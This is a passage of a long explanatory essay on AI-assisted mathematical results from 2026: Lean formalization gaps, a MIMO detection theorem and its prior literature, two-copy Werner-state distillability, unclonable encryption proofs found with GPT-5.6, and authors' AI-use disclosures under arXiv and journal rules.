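If the Lean version fixed ρ before choosing N₀, one could choose N₀ larger than e^(ρ/2). Then 2 log N would be greater than ρ for every N ≥ N₀, so the condition ρ ≥ 2 log N would never hold. The statement would be vacuously true for any detector, including one that always returns the same message. It would still contain all the right symbols, and the kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

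Other discrepancies are harmless, but confirming that takes time. For example, Mathlib's sign function for real numbers returns 0 at 0, while Papailiopoulos's detector rounds 0 to +1. A direct translation would define a slightly different detector, and a reader would have to notice that the two differ only with probability zero.

Running time is hard to formalize in Lean because Lean treats two functions as equal if they always return the same outputs, so the number of steps is not a property of the function. To state the N³ bound, someone would have to define a model of computation with exact real arithmetic and describe the detector as a program in it. Leaving the bound out is easier, but then the formal statement must refer explicitly to the two-step detector. Otherwise, exhaustive search would satisfy a statement that some detector succeeds at 2 log N.

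So the standard reply answers most of Papailiopoulos's objection. He understands every condition in the table better than almost anyone. He didn't know enough Lean to recognize those conditions on the page, but that takes much less Lean than writing a proof. A colleague who knew Lean could also have read the page with him. His unfamiliarity with Lean was a good reason to keep the proof readable and check it himself, but a weaker reason not to have a formal version as well.

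### When Lean covers only part of a result

A formal proof can also give false reassurance if readers assume it covers more than it does. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) studies how many function values an algorithm needs to find the approximate minimum of a convex function of d variables without access to its slopes. A method from 1996 needs about d² values, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the best proven lower bound at the relevant accuracy was only of order d. The paper raises that bound to order d²/log d.

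He writes that the AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved the problem, "not the author of this paper". The model produced a first proof after 148 minutes, showing that about d² values are necessary for an error of order d^(−3). A second session, with 230 minutes of thinking, led to the published theorem, which reaches the same conclusion for a much larger error, of order d^(−1/2). The second result is stronger because a larger error is easier to achieve, yet still requires about d² values.

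Kerger provided a Lean proof to answer what he called "well-warranted" skepticism about AI-assisted mathematics. He says in the main text that it verifies the near-quadratic lower bound, but explains only in the appendix that it covers the first version, with error d^(−3). The improved proof uses Urysohn's inequality, which relates the average width of a convex body to its volume, and Lean's libraries lacked much of the geometry behind it. Readers rely on Kerger's own check for the theorem he published, as they rely on Papailiopoulos's for the MIMO theorem.

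The definitions also limit Kerger's bound to deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices. A separate paper, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026), deals with randomized ones. Someone who read "algorithm" in the Lean file without looking up its definition could easily think the result is broader than it is.

Buzzard came across another kind of partial check in May 2026, when the company Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-generated counterexample to a claim of Erdős. The Lean proof was valid, but it assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof is more than 100 pages long. About a month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used Sol to remove that assumption. Doing so took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

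Some papers state precisely what their Lean files contain. *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) lists the theorems that the kernel checked and the results that the authors did not formalize. It also explains in plain language how the file defines a randomized algorithm, including the condition that the distribution of its random seed is fixed before the function is. An engineer who doesn't know Lean could compare that description with the intended theorem, but someone would still have to confirm that the description matches the code. *Lower Bounds for Randomized Linear-Oracle Optimization over Strongly Convex Sets* (2026) combines Lean proofs of some results with symbolic calculations and numerical tests, and its authors verified all the claims themselves.

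The MIMO theorem would suit this mixed approach. Lean could check exact recovery and the failure of ML detection, while people checked the operation count, which takes about half a page. The proof should be easier to formalize than Kerger's improved bound because it relies on normal tails, counting and a formula for updating a matrix inverse, and uses nothing as specialized as Urysohn's inequality.

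## What was already known, and what the theorem leaves out

Much of what the theorem draws on predates 2026. A statistical physicist could have given the answer, 2 log N, years earlier, and by 2008 engineers were already making a linear first guess and then flipping bits. Papailiopoulos acknowledges both points in the September version of his paper, and his claims there are much more modest than those in the headlines.

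### How message passing predicts the threshold

The best argument that the answer was already known comes from AMP. Divide the received signal by √ρ and write A for H/√N, so that the noise has variance 1/ρ. AMP keeps an estimate m of the message and a residual r, which start at m = 0 and r = y/√ρ. Each round updates them by

$$m' = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m + A^{\mathsf T}r}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad r' = \frac{y}{\sqrt\rho} - Am' + \frac{1-q}{\sigma^2}\,r,$$

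where q is the average squared entry of m′. The tanh acts on each entry separately and gives a value between −1 and 1, close to either end when the evidence for that bit is strong. The last term is AMP's correction term.

In a large random system, each entry of m + Aᵀr behaves like the true bit plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ². State evolution is the rule for how that variance changes from one round to the next. Jeon, Ghods and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Data Detection in Large MIMO*, derive it for complex channels and general symbols. For ±1 bits and a square real channel it becomes

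$$\sigma'^2 = \frac1\rho + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\tanh\frac{1+\sigma Z}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\right],$$

with Z standard normal. The 1/ρ is receiver noise, which never goes away. The rest is interference from bits that are still uncertain, and it shrinks as the estimate improves. Starting from σ² = 1 + 1/ρ and taking ρ = 13.8, which is 2 log N for N = 1,000, the recursion gives:

| Round | Noise variance σ² | Predicted share of wrong bits |
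|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.014% |
| Limit | 0.073 | 0.010% |

The first round is the same as the receiver that compares y with each column of H. By the third round, the predicted error rate is close to the 3.6% of the rounded LMMSE estimate. After six or seven rounds, almost all the interference is gone, and each bit is wrong with probability about Q(√ρ), as it would be without the other 999 bits.

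Setting the expected number of wrong bits to one then gives the same scale as the one-bit calculation for ML detection, including the smaller log log N correction. Anyone who trusted state evolution this far would have concluded that a fast algorithm recovers the message at the ML threshold.

Engineers also had working detectors of this kind. Jeon and colleagues simulated their version of AMP, called LAMA, with 128 transmitters, 128 receivers and QPSK, a format that carries two bits per symbol. The error rates came close to the large-system predictions after a few rounds. In the large-system limit, LAMA matched the individually optimal detector, which minimizes the error probability of each symbol rather than of the whole message.

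### The replica method and Krzakala's article

Physicists had reached the same formulas by another route before AMP existed. They treat exp(−f(x)/2) as the weight of message x and study the sum Z of all 2^N weights. The average of log Z over random channels determines how much a receiver can learn, but averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method starts from the identity

$$\log Z = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{Z^n-1}{n}.$$

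For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same channel and noise, and its average is easier to calculate. Physicists find a formula for whole n and then let n go to zero, a step with no general justification.

Toshiyuki Tanaka applied the replica method to ±1 signals in 2002, and Guo and Verdú extended it to other signals in 2005. The result remained a heuristic for more than a decade, until Reeves and Pfister proved in *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Random Linear Estimation with Gaussian Matrices is Exact* that, under mild conditions, the method gives the correct mutual information and minimum mean-square error in the large-system limit. Barbier and colleagues, including Florent Krzakala, proved related results and showed when AMP reaches that minimum error.

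So Krzakala knew the subject very well when he responded to the MIMO announcement on August 9, 2026, with an article on X titled "MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed". Papailiopoulos cites the article as a discussion of the 2 log N prediction and its relation to recovering every bit. Andrea Montanari and Lenka Zdeborová also commented publicly. Montanari helped introduce AMP in 2009 and later helped prove that state evolution is correct. Zdeborová co-authored one of the proofs about replica formulas.

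Papailiopoulos largely accepts the point about priority. He calls the earlier prediction "genuine prior understanding, not merely a formal analogy", and notes that his model is the same as the one in this literature when the bits are independent fair coin tosses. The value 2 log N should not have surprised anyone who knew the field.

The proof's strategy also has precedents. Making a rough estimate and then correcting it locally is a familiar way to find communities in random networks and to fill in missing entries of a matrix. For some of these problems, researchers had already proved that a fast algorithm achieves exact recovery at the best possible threshold. A closely related problem is ℤ₂ synchronization, where the data are noisy products of pairs of unknown signs. But MIMO data have a different structure, noisy sums through a known channel, and none of the theorems transfers directly.

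### Earlier claims of ML performance

Several researchers had already announced results that sound like the 2026 theorem. Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan claimed in 2008 that one-bit search in a large square system asymptotically matches the error performance of ML detection. They allowed an MMSE first guess and used one in their simulations, so their detector was nearly the same as the one Fable 5 chose.

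The 2008 argument goes wrong when it applies a claim about a fixed message to the message its search returned, a step Lean would have rejected. For example, at an SNR of 4 and N = 1,000, any particular one-bit neighbor has only about a 2.3% chance of fitting better than the true message. But on average about 23 of the 1,000 neighbors do fit better, and a search for better fits will tend to find one of them. The 2008 conclusion is therefore unproved, though it may still be true.

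The 2026 theorem does not repair the earlier claim either, because that claim concerns a fixed SNR, where the first guess gets a fixed fraction of the bits wrong. Papailiopoulos's neighborhood would then have to include messages with a fixed fraction of wrong bits, and his bounds near the threshold cannot cover that many messages at once.

Mihailo Stojnic announced exact ML performance in polynomial time in 2019, with a method called controlled loosening-up. According to Papailiopoulos, Stojnic analyzes the algorithm's individual iterations and its bit error rate at fixed SNR, and reports that it needed few iterations in experiments. His claim is about matching ML's average error rate. He does not guarantee that the algorithm recovers every bit as the SNR grows with N, or give a polynomial bound on the total number of iterations. In 2023 Liu, Ma and Tafazolli claimed ML performance with "square-order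 complexity" in the title of a paper about another detector. Their key derivation assumes that only one bit is wrong and does not account for how the iterations behave.

Other theorems guarantee exact recovery, but for easier channels. One from 2017 requires more than 320 received numbers for each transmitted bit. An algorithm from 2003 finds the exact ML answer in polynomial time if the number of receivers stays fixed as the message grows, so that guarantee doesn't cover square systems.

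The same data can be written as a regression problem with coefficients of zero or one, so Papailiopoulos checked that literature too. A 2022 theorem on iterative recovery requires fewer than half of the coefficients to be nonzero, and far more measurements than nonzero coefficients. A message with equally many +1s and −1s meets neither condition in a square system, because exactly half of its coefficients are nonzero and there are only twice as many measurements as nonzero coefficients. A lattice method from 2021 handles dense coefficients, but with this many measurements its proven guarantee allows only exponentially small noise.

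### Why an average error rate is not enough

Papailiopoulos's reply to the AMP argument is that the state-evolution theorems assume a fixed SNR as N grows, while exact recovery needs the SNR to grow too. At ρ = 10, for example, about 0.08% of the bits stay wrong, which is nearly 800 in a message of a million bits.

Suppose the true error rate of some algorithm were

$$Q(\sqrt\rho)+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

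For every fixed ρ, this error rate tends to Q(√ρ) as N grows, as state evolution predicts. But the second term adds √N wrong bits, which is 1,000 at N = 1,000,000. AMP probably has no such extra errors, but a theorem about averages at fixed SNR doesn't rule them out.

Jeon and colleagues derive thresholds for perfect recovery, but only for channels without noise. Bao, Han and Xu (2025) provide the finite-N theory that might make an AMP proof possible, describing individual coordinates rather than averages.

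The reply is right but narrow, because it defends only the theorem's value as a proof. Anyone who wanted to know what SNR to expect, and accepted a physicist's standard of evidence, already had an answer. Before August 2026, the best proven bound for a fast algorithm was 4 log N, and the physicists' calculation suggested that this was twice what was needed. Papailiopoulos, working with two models, supplied the missing proof, but for a different algorithm from the one the physicists had considered.

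He claims no credit for the channel model, its equivalent forms in coding and regression, the prediction of the threshold, the plan of making a rough guess and then cleaning it up, or local search. He also credits Hansen and Hassibi with the first-order result about ML detection. He does claim, to the best of his knowledge, the first theorem that gives a polynomial-time detector whose chance of any error tends to zero for every message and every ρ ≥ 2 log N. This claim seems fair.

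### How large N has to be

The theorem applies in the limit of large N, and Papailiopoulos does not say how large N must be for its guarantee to hold. Evaluating the constants in his lemmas shows that N would have to be far larger than in any system anyone could build.

| What the proof needs | Smallest N, approximately |
|---|---|
| Failure bound for the first guess below 100% | 9 million |
| Failure bound for the first guess below 10% | A number with 69,000 digits |
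| Neighborhood smaller than the set of all messages | 10^111 |
| Noise bound far from the truth | A number with 800 digits |
| Noise bound near the truth | A number with 12,000 digits |
| Column-sum bound near the truth | A number with 33,000 digits |
| Column-sum bound far from the truth | A number with more than 100 trillion digits |

The first two rows come from the bound 2/(log N)^(1/4), and the third from the radius 4N/(log N)^(1/4).

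The last row is by far the worst. For one set of wrong bits, the chance that the sum of their columns has an unusual length is at most 2e^(−N/128). Write u for (log N)^(1/4). The logarithm of the number of sets in the neighborhood is about (4N/u)(1 + log(u/4)), so the union bound works only if

$$\frac4u\left(1+\log\frac u4\right)<\frac1{128}.$$

This requires u to be above about 4,056, and hence log N to be above about 2.7 × 10^14.

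Choosing better constants can't bring this down to a practical size with this lemma, because the lemma is false at ordinary sizes. When N = 1,000,000, the neighborhood contains every message. If every true bit is +1, one of those messages is wrong in exactly the positions where the first row of H has a positive entry. About half of its bits are wrong, and their entries in the first row average 0.8, so these add up to about 0.4N, which squared is 0.16N². The other rows contribute about 0.5N², as they would for any set of this size. The squared length is therefore about 0.66N², which is 32% above the typical value, while the lemma allows 25%. Smaller sets chosen in the same way break the bound until N has more than four million digits.

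None of this is evidence that the detector performs badly. An unusually long column sum makes a message's misfit even higher than usual, so a detector that starts near the truth and only moves to lower misfit is unlikely to reach that message. The proof covers every message in the neighborhood because that is easier than working out which ones the detector can reach. A proof for realistic sizes would probably have to ignore messages with a high misfit, which would bring back the dependence between the detector's path and the noise that Papailiopoulos's method avoids.

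Papailiopoulos reports no simulations, which would be the natural way to find out how the detector behaves at N = 100 or N = 1,000. They would take little compute, since a laptop solves a system of 1,000 equations in well under a second. The detector's failure rate should be compared with that of ML detection, which itself fails about one time in ten at N = 1,000 and ρ = 2 log N. A similar rate for the detector would be an excellent result. Reducing ML detection's failure rate to one in a hundred takes an SNR of about 18 instead of 13.8, or 1.2 decibels more power.

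### What changes in a real receiver

The University of Wisconsin-Madison clipping correctly introduces MIMO as a technology "widely used in modern mobile networks", but the theorem's version differs from the one in phones and base stations. Some of these differences matter more than others.

TU Berlin's *The MIMO Detection Problem*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual model, in which the channel is complex, the symbols come from a set such as QPSK or 16-QAM, and the receiver estimates the channel from known pilot signals. In the easiest case, QPSK, a complex system with n antennas on each side can be rewritten as a real one with N = 2n bits. But each channel coefficient then appears in two places, so the entries are no longer independent and the theorem does not apply as stated. Most of the descent argument should still hold, because the sum of any fixed set of columns has the same distribution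 as before. The trace bound and the proof that ML detection fails would need small changes.

16-QAM would need a higher threshold. It uses four levels in each dimension instead of two, so neighboring levels are closer together for the same average power. This reduces the penalty for confusing two neighbors by a factor of five, and the one-bit calculation then suggests a threshold of about 10 log N. A proof would also have to handle symbols that can move up or down a level instead of only flipping.

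The square shape matters more in practice. According to Jeon and colleagues, massive MIMO uses hundreds of base-station antennas to serve tens of users. Under Hu and Lu's formula, the penalty for box relaxation is 3 decibels in a square system but less than 0.3 decibels with eight received numbers per transmitted bit. The theorem thus closes a gap that is largest in square systems, which massive MIMO does not use.

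A receiver also never knows H exactly. If estimation errors make up a fraction ε of the variance of each entry, they act roughly like extra noise of variance ρε. With ε = 0.05, an SNR of 13.8 falls to an effective value of about 8, far below the threshold at N = 1,000. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but this is probably harmless for the first guess. In a large square system, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the LMMSE formula is only about 4ρ + 1 times the smallest, or 56 times at this SNR, so rounding errors should reduce accuracy by less than two decimal digits.

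The theorem's most important omission is error-correcting codes, which let a phone work at a much lower SNR. The standard capacity formula for a large square Gaussian channel gives one bit of information per transmitted number at an SNR of about 4.8, however large N is. Uncoded exact recovery at N = 1,000 needs nearly three times that SNR, and the required SNR keeps growing with N.

Engineers who work on this therefore have a different goal. In slides for a talk, *Can more of bad thing be a good thing?*, Richardson (2026) aims to approach capacity on MIMO links and names two obstacles. One is the complexity of good detectors, which he avoids by using linear detection inside an AMP-like scheme. The other is that the detector and the decoder have to pass information back and forth, which would be a significant change in practice. His scheme does not remove this second obstacle.

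One-bit descent may not suit that kind of exchange. A decoder works best when it knows how reliable each bit is. AMP's values between −1 and 1 provide this information directly, but the two-step detector returns only signs. An engineer could recover some of the missing information from the final gains, since a bit is doubtful if flipping it would barely raise the misfit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for these estimates.

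## Two July 2026 problems for which GPT-5.6 was linked to rival proofs

Papailiopoulos had no rival for the MIMO theorem, but other researchers who gave open problems to GPT-5.6 that summer had rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on July 9, and three papers submitted on July 23 answered two open questions in quantum information. One paper was about extracting entanglement from noisy quantum states. The other two, by separate teams using the same model, solved the same encryption problem.

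### Can two poor pairs do what one cannot?

Suppose Alice and Bob, in separate laboratories, share many pairs of entangled particles. The most useful kind of pair is a Bell state, in which two qubits (quantum systems with two levels) are as strongly entangled as possible. Noise usually leaves them with worse pairs, so they try to distill many of these into fewer good ones. Each can do anything to the particles in their own laboratory, and they can phone each other, but they cannot exchange particles.

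Physicists often test ideas about distillation on a family of states that Reinhard Werner described in 1989. Each party holds a system with d levels, and the state is

$$\rho_\alpha=\frac{I+\alpha F}{d^2+\alpha d},$$

where I is the identity, F exchanges the two systems and α lies between −1 and 1. If α is at least −1/d, the state has no entanglement. If α is below −1/2, Alice and Bob can sometimes cut a single copy down to an entangled pair of qubits. That is enough, because they can distill a large supply of such pairs into Bell states.

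The states in between are entangled, but Alice and Bob cannot get an entangled pair of qubits out of any single copy. For d = 4 this range runs from −1/2 up to −1/4. Alice and Bob could each process their halves of two copies together, but it was unclear whether this would help. In 2000 two research groups conjectured that some of these states are bound entangled, meaning that Alice and Bob cannot distill them however many copies they have.

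Even the two-copy case remained unsolved. In 2022 Horodecki, Rudnicki and Życzkowski listed one instance of it, with d = 4 and α = −1/2, as the last of five open problems in quantum information, and announced an award for solving each. *On the two-copy distillability of Werner states* (Fraser, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had settled d = 3 numerically and proved for every d that a second copy doesn't help when α is at least −1/3. The range from −1/2 to −1/3 remained open.

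### The inequality behind the question

Pablo Costa Rico had already turned the problem into one about matrices. Take a matrix C with d² rows and columns, and divide it into a d × d grid of blocks. One partial trace, Tr₁C, adds up the blocks on the diagonal. The other, Tr₂C, replaces every block by its trace. Write ‖C‖² for the sum of the squared sizes of all the entries. Two copies of the state at α = −1/2 are useless for distillation exactly when

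$$\|\mathrm{Tr}_1C\|^2+\|\mathrm{Tr}_2C\|^2\le 2\|C\|^2+\tfrac12|\mathrm{Tr}\,C|^2$$

for every C of rank at most two. The limit on the rank comes from the goal, a pair of systems with two levels each.

For d = 4, the two sides of this inequality are equal when C has a 1 in each of the first two diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. Both ones lie in the first block, so the left side is 2 + 4 and the right side is 4 + 2. Adding a third 1 in the next diagonal position makes the left side 12 and the right side 10.5. The inequality can thus fail for matrices of rank three, so a proof has to use the rank limit.

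### Two proofs with one estimate in common

*A solution to 2-copy distillability of Werner states* (Fu, Gao and Park, 2026) and *Two-copy nondistillability of Werner states* (Bharti, Gajjala and Haug, 2026) both prove that, for every d, a Werner state is two-copy distillable if and only if α is below −1/2. This is also the condition for one copy, so a second copy never helps and the answer to Problem 5 is no.

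The two proofs share an important estimate. Two copies contain four systems, which form two pairs. A vector is doubly antisymmetric if swapping the systems in either pair changes its sign. Both teams show that at most half of the squared length of a suitable rank-two vector can lie in the space of doubly antisymmetric vectors.

They use it differently. Fu and colleagues hold half of the information in C fixed, as a pair of matrices V, and treat the inequality as a statement about the other half, W. They split W into a part along V and a part perpendicular to it. What remains to prove has the form b² ≤ ac, where a and c measure the room left in the two parts and b measures how strongly they interact. They then construct a vector q, depending on V, and let q′ be its rate of change as V moves toward W. Their calculations give

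$$a=2\|q\|^2,\qquad b^2=2|\langle q,q'\rangle|^2,\qquad c\ge\|q'\|^2.$$

The bound on c uses the shared estimate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |⟨q, q′⟩|² ≤ ‖q‖²‖q′‖², so b² ≤ ac.

Bharti and colleagues instead add an extra qubit. They encode one half of C in a quantum state ρ of the two systems and this qubit, chosen so that the qubit looks completely random by itself. The inequality then holds for every C if the operator

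$$I-\rho_{1Q}-\rho_{2Q}+\tfrac12\rho$$

never has a negative eigenvalue. Here ρ₁Q is what remains of the state when one looks only at the first system and the qubit, and ρ₂Q is the same for the second.

This version has an analogue for any number of copies, but the two-copy proof does not extend to it by induction. Taking a partial trace can raise a matrix's rank, so the two-copy theorem may no longer apply after one step. Bharti and colleagues prove weaker results for more copies, for example that three copies are useless for α ≥ −1/6 and four for α ≥ −0.124.

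Fraser and colleagues found a third proof, of a stronger inequality. For matrices of rank at most r, they replace the 2 and the ½ on the right side with r and 1/r. Both sides then equal 12 in the example with three ones. They write C as a sum of r rank-one matrices with equal traces, apply a known inequality to each, and control the cross terms with an identity other researchers had already published. *Sharp Plucker Geometry for Three-Copy Werner Distillation* (August 2026) counts four works that established the two-copy threshold.

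### The dates and the allegation

Bharti and Gajjala announced their result on social media. They described an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol received basic prompts about the problem and returned a proof, and Gajjala said that the team had made no intellectual contribution. The paper by Fu and colleagues appeared on arXiv within hours and did not mention AI. This led to a suggestion that its authors had also used a model without disclosing it.

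Fu and colleagues were first on arXiv, submitting their paper on July 23. The manuscript by Bharti and colleagues is dated July 26, and the one by Fraser and colleagues is dated July 28. A submission date does not show when anyone first had a proof. Bharti and colleagues do not claim priority, and they describe the work of Fu and colleagues as independent.

The timing does not prove the allegation of undisclosed AI use. A complete paper that appears within hours of an announcement was probably well under way beforehand. The shared estimate is also weak evidence. Antisymmetric vectors turn up in a short calculation for rank-one matrices, so several people or models could easily have thought of using them.

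On July 27, Fu and colleagues posted a second version that disclosed their use of AI but did not address the allegation. They wrote that they had used ChatGPT and other AI tools for polishing the language, editing and "exploratory mathematical discussions". They also wrote that some ideas in the proof came up in conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that they had examined, reformulated and verified these suggestions themselves. They do not specify which ideas AI supplied, and the record does not show that they meant to conceal its use in the first version.

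The other two teams' disclosures are broader. Bharti and colleagues write in their abstract that ChatGPT generated the initial proofs, which they verified and rewrote for readability. Fraser and colleagues found their proof with the same model, refined it with Claude Opus and Fable, and checked all the results. Like Papailiopoulos, they used models from both companies on one proof.

### The larger question falls in November

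These results did not prove that bound entangled Werner states exist, because a state that is not distillable with two copies might still be distillable with three or more. *Bound Entanglement with Negative Partial Transpose Exists* (Faisal, 2026) settled that question four months later with an explicit example, the Werner state with d = 8 and α = −3/23. This state is only just entangled, since α is about −0.130 and the boundary is at −0.125. The three-copy bound of Bharti and colleagues covers it, but their four-copy bound narrowly misses it. Faisal's proof covers every number of copies.

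It gets around the induction problem with two matrices, J and Q, that describe a single copy. Faisal shows that J + Q and J − Q have no negative eigenvalues, so in a sense Q lies between −J and J. For ordinary numbers, if q lies between −j and j, then qⁿ is at most jⁿ. The same holds for matrices, with n copies in place of the nth power. Together with two further conditions on Q, this gives an inequality that limits the fidelity of any output to about 0.604, however many copies Alice and Bob use. Fidelity measures how close the output is to a Bell state and equals 1 for a perfect one.

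One consequence of the example is that Alice and Bob can distill Bell states by using this state together with certain others, even though neither kind yields any on its own. A combination of states can therefore have more distillable entanglement than the sum of its parts.

Faisal discloses that AI from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a memory tool for agents, helped find the state and write the paper. The theorem does not settle what happens with three or more copies of the state from Problem 5.

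### An encrypted bit that nobody can share

Anyone can copy an ordinary encrypted file and read the copy later if the key leaks. Quantum mechanics offers a way to prevent this, because no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework for such unclonable encryption in 2019.

Security is defined by a game. A sender encrypts one bit as a set of qubits. An attacker without the key can process the qubits in any way, then divides the result between two receivers, who cannot communicate afterwards. Both receivers then learn the key, and they win if both name the right bit. They can always win half the time, since the attacker can give all the qubits to one receiver and let the other guess. In a good scheme, no attack has a chance of winning more than very slightly above one half.

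*Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026) distinguishes weak security, where the excess over one half only has to tend to zero as the scheme gets larger, from strong security, where it must eventually fall below one over any polynomial. Earlier schemes achieved one goal at the expense of another. Some had too large an excess, some were too slow to run, and others needed quantum keys or extra assumptions. *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption* proved security exactly for small instances and relied on numerical evidence for larger ones.

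*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) avoids all of these drawbacks with a simple scheme. The key assigns each of n qubits one of three measurements, called X, Y and Z, or no measurement, with at least one qubit measured. The sender prepares the qubits so that these measurements give random signs whose product is +1 if the encrypted bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. If the key is X for the first qubit and Z for the second, the receiver makes those two measurements and multiplies the signs. An attacker without the key doesn't know which measurements to make, and the wrong ones destroy the information.

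Ragavan proves that the receivers win with probability at most

$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{4^n-1}}.$$

This is about 91% for one qubit, 51.6% for ten and 50.05% for twenty. With a hundred qubits, the excess over 50% is below one part in a quadrillion. The proof shows that if each receiver decrypts correctly unusually often, they must also disagree often, and they lose whenever they disagree because one of them is wrong.

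### The same model in different hands

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. In July 2026 he and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard it raised as an open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that each then turned to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version that by default coordinates four AI agents in parallel. Neither knew about the other's effort.

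Ragavan let the system work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. After several rounds he had a proof he believed and a rough draft, which he cleaned up and reorganized. Ragavan writes in his disclosure that the model found the proof "in an extended conversation with the author" and drafted a preliminary version of the paper.

Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth, a professor at UC Santa Barbara. They ran the model inside a harness, a program built at UCLA that makes AI models propose and criticize solutions, rather than steering it through a conversation. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say New Quantum Encryption Method Can’t Be Copied* quotes their disclosure that the construction and main ideas were "generated entirely by Codex using GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The two professors refined and verified the proofs.

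According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, they submitted their paper to arXiv on July 23 at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and eighteen minutes later. That day Ragavan also sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who was one of Ananth's doctoral students. Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth. He noticed the overlap before either paper was public and put the authors in touch.

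They settled credit by merging their work into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026). The paper lists all three names alphabetically, so the three-hour difference gives nobody priority. It also includes a table of how they used AI for each activity. Ragavan's own paper stayed online, with a revised version dated July 28.

Broadbent and several collaborators had a fourth claim to credit. They had published essentially the same construction earlier in 2026, without a proof that it had the stronger security. Ananth recognized the scheme only shortly before posting. The model's first proposal was therefore not a new encryption scheme, although the proof was new. Broadbent told Scientific American that in hindsight it was "an obvious thing to look into". The detector in the MIMO proof was not new either.

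The near-simultaneous papers also may not independently confirm each other, because two runs of the same model may share a mistake. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* discusses this problem. The better evidence is that people in both teams checked the arguments, and that Broadbent and another specialist, Andrea Coladangelo, found the results convincing.

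Coladangelo soon used the model as well. In *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) describe giving GPT-5.6 Ultra both July papers and asking whether a simpler scheme, with two kinds of measurement instead of three, was also secure. It returned a correct proof. They then asked for a different proof based on the Goldreich–Levin method, and the model found one. By this method, anyone who can guess the parity of randomly chosen hidden bits can recover all the hidden bits. The second proof shows that if both receivers could guess the encrypted bit, both could recover a whole hidden string, which earlier results rule out.

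### How much the people did

The table compares these disclosures with the footnote in the MIMO paper.

| Paper | What the authors credit to AI | What they did themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Papailiopoulos | Proofs and initial manuscript | Posed the problem, directed simplification, verified and edited |
| Bharti and colleagues | Initial proofs | Prompted, verified and rewrote |
| Fraser and colleagues | Finding, refining and writing up the results | Checked all results |
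| Fu and colleagues, second version | Some proof ideas, language and editing | Examined, reformulated and verified the suggestions |
| Ananth and Sahai, before the merger | Construction and main proof ideas | Supplied the harness ideas, refined and verified |
| Ragavan | Proof and preliminary draft | Guided the conversation, checked and reorganized |
| Coladangelo and colleagues | The result and both proofs | Chose the question and the second method, developed an explanation |

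Under First Proof's standard, an autonomous proof contains no mathematical idea from a person. Gajjala's account describes the clearest case. Ananth and Sahai come close, although their harness made the model criticize its own work, a step Papailiopoulos arranged himself. Ragavan's case is harder to classify because "redirecting" a model can mean telling it to try again or giving it a hint. Coladangelo and colleagues supplied a mathematical idea for their second proof, but the model had already found the first without it.

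Papailiopoulos seems to have spent more effort than most of them on making a finished proof understandable. Coladangelo and colleagues had a similar aim and write that they tried to "do our part" by explaining conceptually why the encryption is secure.

### What arXiv and journals required

The rules that applied to these papers were mostly written in 2023, when the main worry was AI-generated text. arXiv asked authors to report significant use of text-generating AI according to the standards of their field. It barred them from listing a model as an author and held each author responsible for the whole paper, including any errors the model made.

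Journals set similar conditions. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, held that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Nature's journals asked authors to document their use of language models, usually in the methods section, but exempted copy editing. IEEE, which publishes much of the research on MIMO detection, asked authors to use the acknowledgments to name the AI system, identify the sections with AI-generated content and briefly explain how they had used the system.

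In his footnote, Papailiopoulos credits the models with the results as well as the draft, which is more than arXiv required. An IEEE journal might also have required him to say which sections came from which model. Bharti and colleagues likewise explain where their proof came from and state that the software is not an author.

Whether arXiv's rule covers Fu and colleagues' use of AI depends on what counts as "significant". Polishing sentences would hardly count, while taking the central idea of a proof from a model surely would. By their own statement, their use fell somewhere between the two, and arXiv's rule left such cases to the standards of each field. Quantum information theorists had had little time to agree on any standards by then, in July 2026, two weeks after the release of GPT-5.6.

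## Alpöge's results with Claude: a counterexample and a long proof

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample on X that was short enough to fit in the post. In August he announced a 108-page proof there, which specialists struggled to read. He said very little about how he had used Claude for either result.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes n complex numbers and returns n complex numbers, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches small volumes. Near any point where the determinant is nonzero, the map is invertible, so different inputs give different outputs.

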